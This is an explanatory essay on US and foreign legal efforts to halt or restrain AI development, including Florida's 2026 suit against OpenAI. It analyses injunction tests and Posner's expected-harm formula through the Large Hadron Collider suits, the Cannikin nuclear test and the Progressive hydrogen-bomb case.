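# Courts, lawmakers and the fear of extinction: legal attempts to halt or restrain AI development

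## What a court must find before it stops a technology

Since 2023, and far more often since the summer of 2026, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and lawmakers in the United States have tried to use the law to halt or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that companies are building systems nobody can reliably control, which could lead to catastrophe and, at worst, human extinction. Opponents answer that the disaster is speculative and that a halt would be unlawful or would itself cause serious harm. Some of these attempts are lawsuits seeking an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires conduct and is enforced by penalties for contempt. Others rely on bills or on powers that regulators already hold.

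Legal attempts to halt or restrain AI development all raise the question of whether the law may stop a useful technology because of a disaster that has not happened. On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and approval. In his motion, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he described the company's work as "potentially civilization-ending endeavors". Courts faced the same question earlier, when plaintiffs sued to stop particle colliders that they feared would destroy the planet.

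### Courts, legislatures and regulators

A legislature can act on a forecast. Within constitutional limits, it can hear anyone, weigh jobs against safety or national security as it likes, and write one rule for every company. A court has to wait until somebody sues. The judge considers the evidence the two sides bring, applies existing law, and normally binds only the parties. A judge who thinks a company is reckless but finds no law against what it does must dismiss the case. Regulators fall somewhere between legislatures and courts. They can employ specialists, inspect, and require permission in advance, but only as far as a statute allows.

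In the California case *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), Chief Justice Bird upheld an injunction against a company that ran a hazardous-waste site. The county had a zoning ordinance, and its planning commission had issued the company a permit, which the trial judge read as covering mainly geothermal and pesticide waste. The county's planning director found that about two thirds of the waste came from other industries. Bird reasoned that when lawmakers ban an activity and authorize injunctions against it, they have already judged it harmful, so a judge mainly has to ask whether the defendant probably broke the rule. The court therefore did not have to decide whether hazardous-waste dumps are a good idea. Most AI plaintiffs have no rule written for the danger they fear, so they argue from older, more general law.

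Lawmakers, or voters through a ballot measure, can also undo a court order. In 2020 a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors. An appeals court put the order on hold, on condition that both chief executives swear their companies had a plan to comply if the order stood and a pending ballot measure failed. The court upheld the order in October, but in November voters passed the measure, Proposition 22, which changed the rule for app-based drivers.

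### Who may sue, and under what law

A federal judge first asks whether the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must show a concrete harm of their own that is actual or imminent, caused by the defendant, and within the court's power to remedy. Extinction would injure the plaintiff, but it would injure everyone else just as much, and federal courts distrust complaints that any citizen could bring. Imminence is probably the bigger obstacle, since the plaintiff has to tie a particular danger to a near date. Remedy is also a problem, because an order against one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Attorneys general can establish standing more easily when a statute authorizes them to sue for the public.

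A judge may also decline a case under the political question doctrine, which covers issues that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president and issues that no workable legal standard can settle. How much danger a country should accept for the sake of a powerful technology seems to be such an issue. But a plaintiff who relies on a statute or the common law can reply that the court need only decide whether the company broke a specific legal rule.

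The most flexible common-law rule is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Courts have applied it to blocked roads and polluted rivers. Governments usually bring the claim, because a private plaintiff normally has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, which is hard when the feared harm is human extinction. Florida pleads public nuisance against OpenAI alongside deceptive trade practices, negligence and defective design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. This flexibility appeals to plaintiffs because the rule can cover AI, which nobody had to foresee when the doctrine took shape. Defendants object to it because a judge who decides what is "unreasonable" for a whole industry comes close to legislating.

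Even a plaintiff with a good claim may ask for an order that the court cannot give. A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it is published, and US constitutional law almost always forbids it. Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, so a developer can argue that an order against releasing a model is a prior restraint. An order against training a model looks more like a restriction on conduct, though that distinction is open to dispute.

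Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters most to the states. Congress can preempt state law expressly by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find a state rule preempted because it conflicts with a federal one or because federal law leaves no room for state rules. Even if a state wins a case under its own law, Congress could later preempt that law.

### The federal test

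Trials take years, so plaintiffs who fear a disaster ask for a preliminary injunction, one that holds only until the court decides the case (Florida calls it a temporary injunction). The federal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). A plaintiff must show:

1. that they are likely to win on the merits;
2. that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later put right, if the judge refuses the order;
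3. that the balance of hardships tips in their favor;
4. that the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups sued to protect whales from the Navy's use of sonar in 14 training exercises off southern California. They argued that the Navy first had to prepare a full environmental impact statement. The lower courts held that plaintiffs with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts called that standard too lenient and said the harm must be likely. He added that even likely harm to the whales would not have been enough, because the Navy's need to train against quiet submarines plainly outweighed it. The Court threw out the two restrictions the Navy had challenged.

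One remark in the opinion could help an AI plaintiff. Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". Developing the most advanced AI models is a new type of activity, and its effects are poorly known. But Roberts did not say that a plaintiff can prove less when an activity is new, and he was discussing a statute meant to produce information before the government acts.

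Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, defended a sliding scale, under which a very strong legal case can make up for a lower likelihood of harm. She wrote that the Court had never rejected that approach and that she did not read *Winter* as doing so. She also thought the harm in this case was likely enough, because the Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and nearly 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. Yet she agreed with the majority that a judge should not act merely to prevent the possibility of some remote future injury, and that agreement matters more to anyone suing over extinction than the dispute over the sliding scale.

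### Posner's formula

The four-part test lists what a judge must look at. It gives little help with how to trade one part against another. Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a contract dispute over surgical staplers, proposed a way to do it. A judge who rules before trial acts in haste on an incomplete record and may be wrong in either direction. Refusing the order is a mistake if the plaintiff later wins, and granting it is a mistake if the plaintiff later loses. The judge should choose the course whose expected mistake costs less, which means granting the order if

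P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Hp and Hd also include any irreparable harm to third parties from the same decision. Rearranged, the condition for granting the order is P > Hd / (Hp + Hd), which gives the minimum chance of winning the plaintiff needs.

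In a hypothetical case, a distributor would permanently lose $10 million without the order, and a manufacturer would lose $5 million because of it. The distributor has a 40 percent chance of winning. The judge multiplies the distributor's loss by that chance, which gives $4 million, and the manufacturer's loss by the 60 percent chance that the distributor will lose the case, which gives $3 million. Because the first figure is larger, the judge grants the order, even though the distributor will probably lose in the end. If the manufacturer would lose $8 million instead, the second figure rises to $4.8 million and the judge refuses. The distributor would then need more than a 44 percent chance of winning to get the order, up from 33 percent.

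Posner said that his formula restated the familiar test in compact form and was not a new legal standard. Judge Swygert, who dissented, was unconvinced. He wrote that nobody can measure P, Hp or Hd, and correctly noted that the majority had never put numbers into its own formula. Even in this dispute over staplers, estimates of the unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and nobody had quantified the threatened loss. Still, the formula's aim is not unique to Posner. Three years earlier, Bird had written for the California Supreme Court that any such test should minimize the harm that a mistaken interim decision may cause.

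### An extinction-sized harm

Suppose the harm on the left side is the death of everyone. P is still the chance that the plaintiff is right on the law, not the chance of the disaster. The chance of the disaster, q, is counted in the harm, Hp. If L is the value of what would be lost, then Hp = q × L.

Posner himself later put a dollar value on L. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson's article on the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, works through the calculation. Posner took $50,000 per life, a low figure that he thought suited very small risks, multiplied it by a world population of six billion, and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion. Johnson instead valued each year of life at $129,000, for six billion people over the five billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and got $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴).

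The table puts these two prices into the formula, for an imaginary order that would cost a developer $10 billion it could never recover.

| Value of the loss (L) | Chance of disaster before trial (q) | Chance that the plaintiff wins (P) | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $12 billion | $8 billion | Granted |
| $600 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 20% | $0.12 billion | $8 billion | Refused |
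| $3.87 septillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1% | $38.7 billion | $9.9 billion | Granted |

In the first row, the judge shuts the developer down even though the plaintiff will probably lose and the disaster will almost certainly not happen. The second row reverses the result by changing only the guess for q, which nobody knows to within a factor of 100. The third row is the most troubling, because L is so large that a hopeless lawsuit over a one-in-a-trillion danger outweighs a $10 billion loss. If L is infinite, as one might reasonably say of the end of humanity, the plaintiff wins whenever P and q are both above zero. Johnson points out that the result then depends on how a court reads expert evidence. The physicists who vouched for the collider found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which makes the expected harm zero if it means no risk at all, but infinite if it means a risk of one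 in a trillion.

Putting a finite price on extinction also gives unreliable results, because modest changes in the guesses can turn a loss into a gain. Posner's cost-benefit analysis of an earlier American collider assumed $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 trillion (discounted from $600 trillion). The result was a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion, cut the value of a life to $35,000 and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but including it still gives a gain of about $950 million. Economists have since built more careful models of how much risk to accept, but a judge at a preliminary hearing has no agreed figure to use.

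The defendant can also claim enormous harms. Since harm to third parties counts, a developer can include in Hd the deaths of patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved. Stephen Hawking made a larger claim for the collider, calling it "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". Once both sides plead extinction, the formula has an enormous number on each side and doesn't help a court decide which is larger.

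### Why courts ask for a minimum likelihood

Requiring a minimum probability of harm avoids these problems. If irreparable harm must be likely, a judge who finds it merely conceivable doesn't need to multiply its probability by its severity. Without that minimum, anyone could stop any new technology by describing a sufficiently terrible accident. Johnson warns in *The Black Hole Case* that judges would then become the puppets of frivolous objectors, who could halt any science too complicated for a layperson to follow. A preliminary hearing can take place ten days after the defendant gets notice of it, which gives a judge little time to learn particle physics or machine learning.

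Under the requirement that harm be "likely", however, a court could accept the most alarming evidence in the file and still refuse the order. Florida's motion quotes a former OpenAI employee, now at the rival developer Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as reported in WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). If the figure is exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the ten years, the chance that it happens during a two-year lawsuit is about 2 percent. Aviation regulators ground aircraft over far smaller risks, but 2 percent is not "likely" on an ordinary reading of *Winter*. Johnson worries that if judges always decline to intervene, no court can review a scientific community's verdict on the safety of its own experiments. He proposes that judges examine the people instead of the physics,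 asking whether groupthink or self-interest has made their assurances of safety unreliable.

### The lower bar for state governments

Plaintiffs can get around the minimum requirement by pleading smaller harms that have already happened. State governments have another option, because some state courts require them to prove less.

Under California's ordinary test, a judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how the interim harms on each side compare. Bird held that when a government body enforces a law that specifically provides for injunctions, a reasonable probability of winning creates a presumption that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the actual harms. The waste company failed to show such harm because it could go on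 handling the waste its permit allowed. A developer ordered to stop all training would have a much better argument that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

To win an injunction in Florida, a private plaintiff must prove a substantial likelihood of success, the lack of an adequate remedy at law, irreparable harm and service to the public interest. Jimerson Firm's *The Four Things You Must Prove to Win an Injunction in Florida* (2026) quotes this test from the state's supreme court. Each element needs competent substantial evidence, according to an opinion from the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2025). The attorney general, suing under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, has to prove only a substantial likelihood of success. The leading example is Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal's *E-Racer Tech, LLC v. Office Of The Attorney General* (2016),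 about a company that used fake virus warnings to sell computer repairs. WPTV reports that Attorney General Uthmeier relies on this lower standard against OpenAI.

If the court accepts that, it has to decide whether OpenAI probably deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, rather than how likely extinction is. Judges handle consumer protection questions all the time (the hearing in the repair case took 13 days). But OpenAI could object to the remedy. In *Winter*, Roberts wrote that the plaintiffs' underlying claim was that the Navy had to prepare a report, not that it had to stop using sonar, so the claim gave a judge no basis for stopping the sonar. OpenAI could similarly argue that misleading advertising justifies correcting the advertising but is a weak reason to stop the company from building models. An order might also have limited reach, because the provision that Florida invokes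 makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it has any force over model development elsewhere.

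## The particle collider suits: courts and a claimed risk to the whole planet

The closest precedents for a lawsuit about human extinction concern the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometer ring under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European physics laboratory, designed it to smash protons together at seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider. From 2008, opponents who believed it could destroy the Earth asked courts in Switzerland, Germany, Hawaii and Strasbourg to stop it or limit its energy. They all lost, and no judge tried to assess their physics claims independently.

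### Strange matter and black holes

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who sued in Hawaii, described three possible disasters. The first was a strangelet, a tiny clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it consumed the planet. The second was a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, which might set off a similar runaway reaction. The third was a microscopic black hole, which caused most of the controversy.

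Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* how the physicists' reassurances changed. In 1999 a team reviewing an American collider calculated that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later other physicists, among them Steven Giddings, worked out that if space has hidden extra dimensions, CERN's new collider might make one every second. CERN's reviewers accepted this in 2003, but replied that such black holes would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Nobody has ever observed Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped to establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that it remained an open question whether real black holes emit it. (Unruh later said that physics would have to be really weird for them not to evaporate.)

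Giddings and the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on evaporation. They used cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth and other bodies, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce. If such collisions made anything dangerous, it should have destroyed those bodies long ago. CERN's safety group estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 collider programs on Earth.

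That argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it could pass through the Earth, because atoms are mostly empty space. In the collider, two protons meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If the collider could make a dangerous black hole, cosmic rays should have made the same kind inside those stars, and the stars would no longer exist.

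The physicists' language grew more confident as their findings moved to higher levels of CERN. Giddings and Mangano had ruled out any significant risk. The safety group wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, reviewing the same work, excluded "any possibility" of danger.

Two critics got the most attention. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that the Earth might last little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. A German physicist who commented at CERN's request called his argument invalid and inconsistent. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, made a more careful argument that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had considered might also pass through white dwarfs, in which case the stars' survival would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. He asked CERN to raise the collider's energy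 in steps, not to abandon it.

The collider has been running since 2010, and close to full energy since 2015. That is strong evidence against Rössler's five-year figure, but it does not test the slowest scenarios. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a stable black hole in a universe with one extra dimension would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

### Sancho v. Department of Energy

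Wagner and Sancho filed their complaint in March 2008, without a lawyer. They sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had helped pay for the collider, so the plaintiffs argued that those agencies first had to write an environmental impact statement. They also named CERN as a defendant. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one of the plaintiffs admitted that he did not know whether CERN would show up.

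On September 26, 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the whole of *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* because the American share in the collider was not a major federal action. The agencies had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and appeals judges had already held in another case that 10 percent was too little. Gillmor did not count funds that the agencies had only budgeted for later years. She also considered control. The United States could send an observer to CERN's council but had no vote. Without a major federal action, the statute did not apply, so she had no jurisdiction.

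The plaintiffs had also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, which allows action against serious or irreversible harm before the harm is scientifically proved. Gillmor rejected that claim at the hearing because no treaty or statute had made the European documents part of American law. She did not rule on the government's argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing. She wrote that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but that Congress had not passed the environmental statute to bring that debate into federal court. She quoted the Supreme Court's view that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

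Wagner appealed. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three appeals judges upheld the dismissal on August 24, 2010, but for a different reason, which was that Wagner had no standing. They found that he failed all three parts of the test:

- **Injury.** He had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.
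- **Causation.** CERN built and ran the collider, so the destruction of the Earth would not result from the US government's failure to write a report.
- **Remedy.** Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party, and a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the collider.

The decision was unpublished and does not bind later courts. Two of its three grounds also arose from suing the wrong defendant, and a plaintiff who sued an American AI developer directly would avoid them. That plaintiff would find it much harder to overcome the finding on injury.

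Suing CERN itself was difficult for other reasons. A Swiss court dismissed a case because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. Johnson thought an Illinois court could have heard such a case, since Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, processes a good part of the collider's data. He also found a precedent for the claim. In 1946, in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, a railroad wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused because a landslide was unlikely to happen just as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed him and wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

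Taken literally, that sentence would require no minimum likelihood of harm. But the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and the only doubt was whether it would hit anything. The collider plaintiffs could not show that the first step in their chain of events would ever happen. The landslide case also predates *Winter* by more than 60 years.

### What the German court required

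A German woman living in Zurich asked Germany's administrative courts to make the German government use its membership in CERN to limit the collider to the energies of older machines. The courts refused. She then argued that the government had violated its constitutional duty to protect her life, a duty that American constitutional law does not generally impose.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to hear her complaint on February 18, 2010, but the standard it stated is much more favorable to people who fear a catastrophe than the one in *Winter*. The greater the possible harm to life, the judges wrote, the lower the probability at which the state must act. An event of apocalyptic size must be "practically excluded" under current science and technology. If experts seriously discuss such an event, or cannot completely rule it out, the state must take precautions, and where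 the state itself helps create the risk, it must stop. Everyone in a technological society has to live with the residual risk, which is purely hypothetical and can never be excluded.

The complainant lost because she had not shown a danger to which this standard could apply. The court required someone who warns of a catastrophe to give a coherent account of how it would come about. That means:

- dealing with the evidence against the warning, at a serious technical level;
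- not relying on general distrust of the laws of physics, or on extra assumptions that contradict established knowledge;
- describing a chain of causes that others can check independently;
- not simply demanding that the state prove the warning false.

Some of her additional theories, such as one about an "atto-quasar", had never been published or even worked out in outline. The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from any of these requirements. The judges reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by devising a warning about it.

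The judges also declined to settle the physics themselves, because weighing scientific opinion is the government's job and a court only checks whether the government did it responsibly. In the papers before them, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority considered them refuted. The judges contrasted this with earlier nuclear power cases, where nobody disputed that radioactivity could kill and the question was whether engineers could contain it.

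A court in North Rhine-Westphalia later relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports to find a hazard impossible, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. The reports seem a little less conclusive than the ruling because their main argument changed. The 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, but by 2008 CERN's reviewers were relying mainly on the survival of white dwarfs.

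Opponents also asked the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for interim measures, its version of a preliminary injunction, in a case against Austria. The court refused on August 29, 2008, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. But a few days later, Physics Today's *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (2008) noted that the claims in Strasbourg and Hawaii were both still under consideration.

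### Judging the experts instead of the physics

Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. A judge could not hope to check the calculations. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, seemed to doubt that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow the paper by Giddings and Mangano.

The usual rules on expert evidence help less than one would expect. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges should ask whether a theory is testable and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. But only the destruction of the planet could confirm the critics' theory. General acceptance heavily favors CERN, but the plaintiffs' whole complaint is that those scientists have misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

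Johnson proposes that judges instead examine the people who gave the reassurances. They would ask whether the underlying theory is defective, whether the scientific work is faulty, whether the scientists were credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or influence shaped their conclusions. His history of the collider gives a judge plenty of material on these questions. The 1999 assurance about black holes lasted two years. Two 1999 papers on strangelets contained serious mathematical errors that made the risk look smaller. Giddings and Mangano answered one of Plaga's arguments within three weeks but, as of late 2009, had not answered the other. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in CERN's own theory division, and Ellis told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the collider working.

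This is uncomfortable for CERN, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. People with a stake in an answer are often right, and Johnson concedes that every possible witness has one, since the experts fear either for their careers or for their lives. A stronger objection is that experts with a stake write the safety case for almost every new technology, so a judge who disqualified them could stop almost anything. The German judges would leave the assessment to the government, but that is a weaker safeguard when the government is a member of the organization running the experiment. Johnson's questions seem most useful as grounds for ordering an independent review, which does far less harm than a ban if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

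### The chance that the safety analysis is wrong

A different criticism requires no suspicion of anyone's motives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that honest experts make mistakes. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

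where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed.

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is just under one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

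One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the rate of serious flaws. A study of medical journals that the three cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Physics may do better, but it has had failures too. One safety analysis for the earlier American collider used about 30 steps to find a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, vastly larger than the risk it calculated. The analysis did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

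Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to CERN. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the new collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. But they credited Giddings and Mangano with combining separate arguments, because a mistake in one would not undermine the others. The arguments were that black holes should evaporate, that any that did not should keep an electric charge that would stop them inside ordinary bodies, and that white dwarfs survive.

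In reply to objections, Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty raises the estimate more than it lowers it, because a figure of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They say their argument doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that harmless. No known mechanism links pencils to the end of the world, so *not* dropping one is just as likely to cause it. Their own paper may also be wrong, but even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is, the estimate in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

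The weak point, they admit, is that the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody knows that value. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Even if the white-dwarf argument failed, a disaster would require hidden dimensions of the right kind and black holes that do not evaporate and that grow quickly. If the chance of all that is one in a million, the total in the example only doubles, to two in a billion. If it is one in a billion, the total barely changes. According to Johnson's later paper, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The formula is a good reason to distrust very small numbers like this one, but it doesn't give a judge a number to use instead.

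### Where the AI cases differ

CERN's physicists called the collider's risk negligible, and nearly everyone in their field agreed. The best-known critics came from outside the field. In AI, some of the warnings come from developers, including company heads who call the risk of catastrophe substantial.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing risk in public, argues that the worry about tiny probabilities of enormous disasters hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The possibility of a flawed safety analysis also matters much less for AI, because, as Ord and colleagues note, when the estimated risk is already around 10 percent, allowing for error might move it to 10.001 percent.

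But a developer's 10 percent, unlike CERN's figure, is a personal judgment with no agreed theory behind it and nothing like the white dwarfs to check it against, and other experts put the risk far lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the use of such rough estimates when a decision cannot wait. Johnson's questions about bias are also harder to answer. Statements against the speaker's own interest are usually credible, but a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Under the German standard, a plaintiff could quote the defendant to show that experts take the danger seriously, but would still have to explain, in steps that others can check, how the defendant's models would cause the catastrophe.

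## A nuclear test, a bomb article and modified crops: what earlier rulings did

The collider's opponents could not explain, step by step, how the disaster they feared would happen. In several other disputes, over a nuclear test, a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and genetically modified organisms, the people seeking a court order could point to a more concrete danger, and judges often granted the order. Most of these disputes ended long ago, so we can ask whether the fears proved right, what losses the delays caused and whether the orders achieved anything.

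### The Cannikin test

In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission prepared to explode a five-megaton hydrogen bomb about a mile beneath Amchitka, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The test, code-named Cannikin, was for the warhead of the Spartan, a missile designed to destroy incoming Soviet missiles. Opponents feared that the blast would set off a great earthquake, which would send a tsunami across the Pacific, and that radioactive water would leak into the sea.

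The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility and other groups sued under the environmental statute that the collider plaintiffs later used in Hawaii. The groups got further than those plaintiffs because nobody disputed that a nuclear test was a major federal action, and the government did not contest their standing. The statute only requires agencies to study and disclose dangers, so the groups' lawyer, David Sive, agreed that it was not the court's role to weigh them. He argued that the commission's environmental impact statement had left out the views of the government's own scientists who were worried about the test.

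The commission had predicted no significant harm from shaking, but Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, wrote in a memo that great earthquakes, of magnitude 8 or more, seemed to result from a series of smaller shocks, and that Cannikin, at about magnitude 7, might be enough to trigger one. He conceded that large earthquakes near Amchitka had not caused destructive tsunamis, but thought nobody could quantify the chance of one. The two sides disagreed even more about leakage. The commission thought contaminated water would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Train, relying on the US Geological Survey, thought it might take less than ten, and that the radioactivity might then be 100,000 times the permitted level.

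The Supreme Court heard *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger* on Saturday, November 6, 1971, a few hours before the explosion. According to the transcript, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the seven sitting justices that crews had already lowered the bomb into its shaft and plugged the hole. At 12:30 that afternoon they would have to switch off the pumps that kept it working, and after that they could only fire it at five o'clock or abandon it. Because of bad weather, any postponement would last at least three days. Griswold said the danger of a malfunction would double each day, and that a failure would set the test back a year. He added that a larger underground explosion had taken place "on the other side of the world" a year earlier, and that no one had asked a court to stop it.

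Sive wanted only a few days and offered to file his full petition by noon on Sunday. When he mentioned the commission's power to build machines that could "virtually destroy the earth", a justice told him not to indulge in rhetoric.

The Court refused the order in a single sentence, without giving reasons. The vote was 4 to 3, with Justices Douglas, Brennan and Marshall dissenting. Douglas attached a long list of what he considered defects in the impact statement. Brennan and Marshall argued that once the bomb went off, no court could decide whether the test was legal. Three days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had also let the test go ahead in *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Seaborg* (1971), despite substantial doubt that the impact statement was adequate.

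The bomb exploded on schedule and shook the ground about as hard as the scientists had predicted. No great earthquake or tsunami followed. The shock killed at least several hundred sea otters. Surveys decades later found the local seafood safe to eat.

This result is only weak evidence of how large the risk was, because a single test can easily go well even when the risk is high. Suppose that before the test somebody thought two estimates of the chance of a great earthquake were equally likely, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. A quiet outcome was 90 percent likely if the first estimate was right and almost certain if the second was. After the quiet outcome, that person should still give the 1 in 10 estimate a probability of about 47 percent, down from 50.

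With hindsight, a year's delay would probably have done the country little harm. The United States deployed the Spartan in 1975 and shut down its only site within months. Some people doubted the need for the test at the time, including one opponent whose statement appears in the Congressional Record and who did not consider Cannikin a compelling factor in missile defense. But the justices could not know how the program would end, and Griswold had told them that peace depended on it.

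An order would have worked, since there was one defendant, one bomb and one site, and the government promised to obey. But the plaintiffs ran short of time. In August a district judge had ruled against them after a short hearing and stopped them from obtaining documents. In the view of Environmental Law Reporter (1971), the resulting delay may have lost them the case. They got the key papers only in the week of the test, when the bomb was almost ready and a postponement threatened to ruin the test. This gave the government a strong argument it had lacked in July. In terms of Posner's formula, a defendant can increase Hd, the harm that an order would do to it, by continuing its work during the lawsuit.

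### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, it was the government that sought a court order, this time to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. He had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear arms. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which lets courts forbid the disclosure of restricted nuclear data.

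In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about hydrogen bombs. He issued a temporary order on March 9 and replaced it with a preliminary injunction on March 28. Cabinet members had told him in sworn statements that the article would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. The magazine's experts replied that a competent physicist could work out the principles from material already in print.

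Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to argue about policy. He weighed the damage that wrongly stopping the article would do to a cherished constitutional right against the risk that wrongly allowing it would open the way to nuclear annihilation, which would leave nobody with any rights.

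Posner later put this comparison into a formula, and both have the same weakness when one of the harms is annihilation. The Progressive recalls arguing that its article did not threaten the "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm" that could justify such an order. The encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive* describes this prior restraint as the first of its kind in American history.

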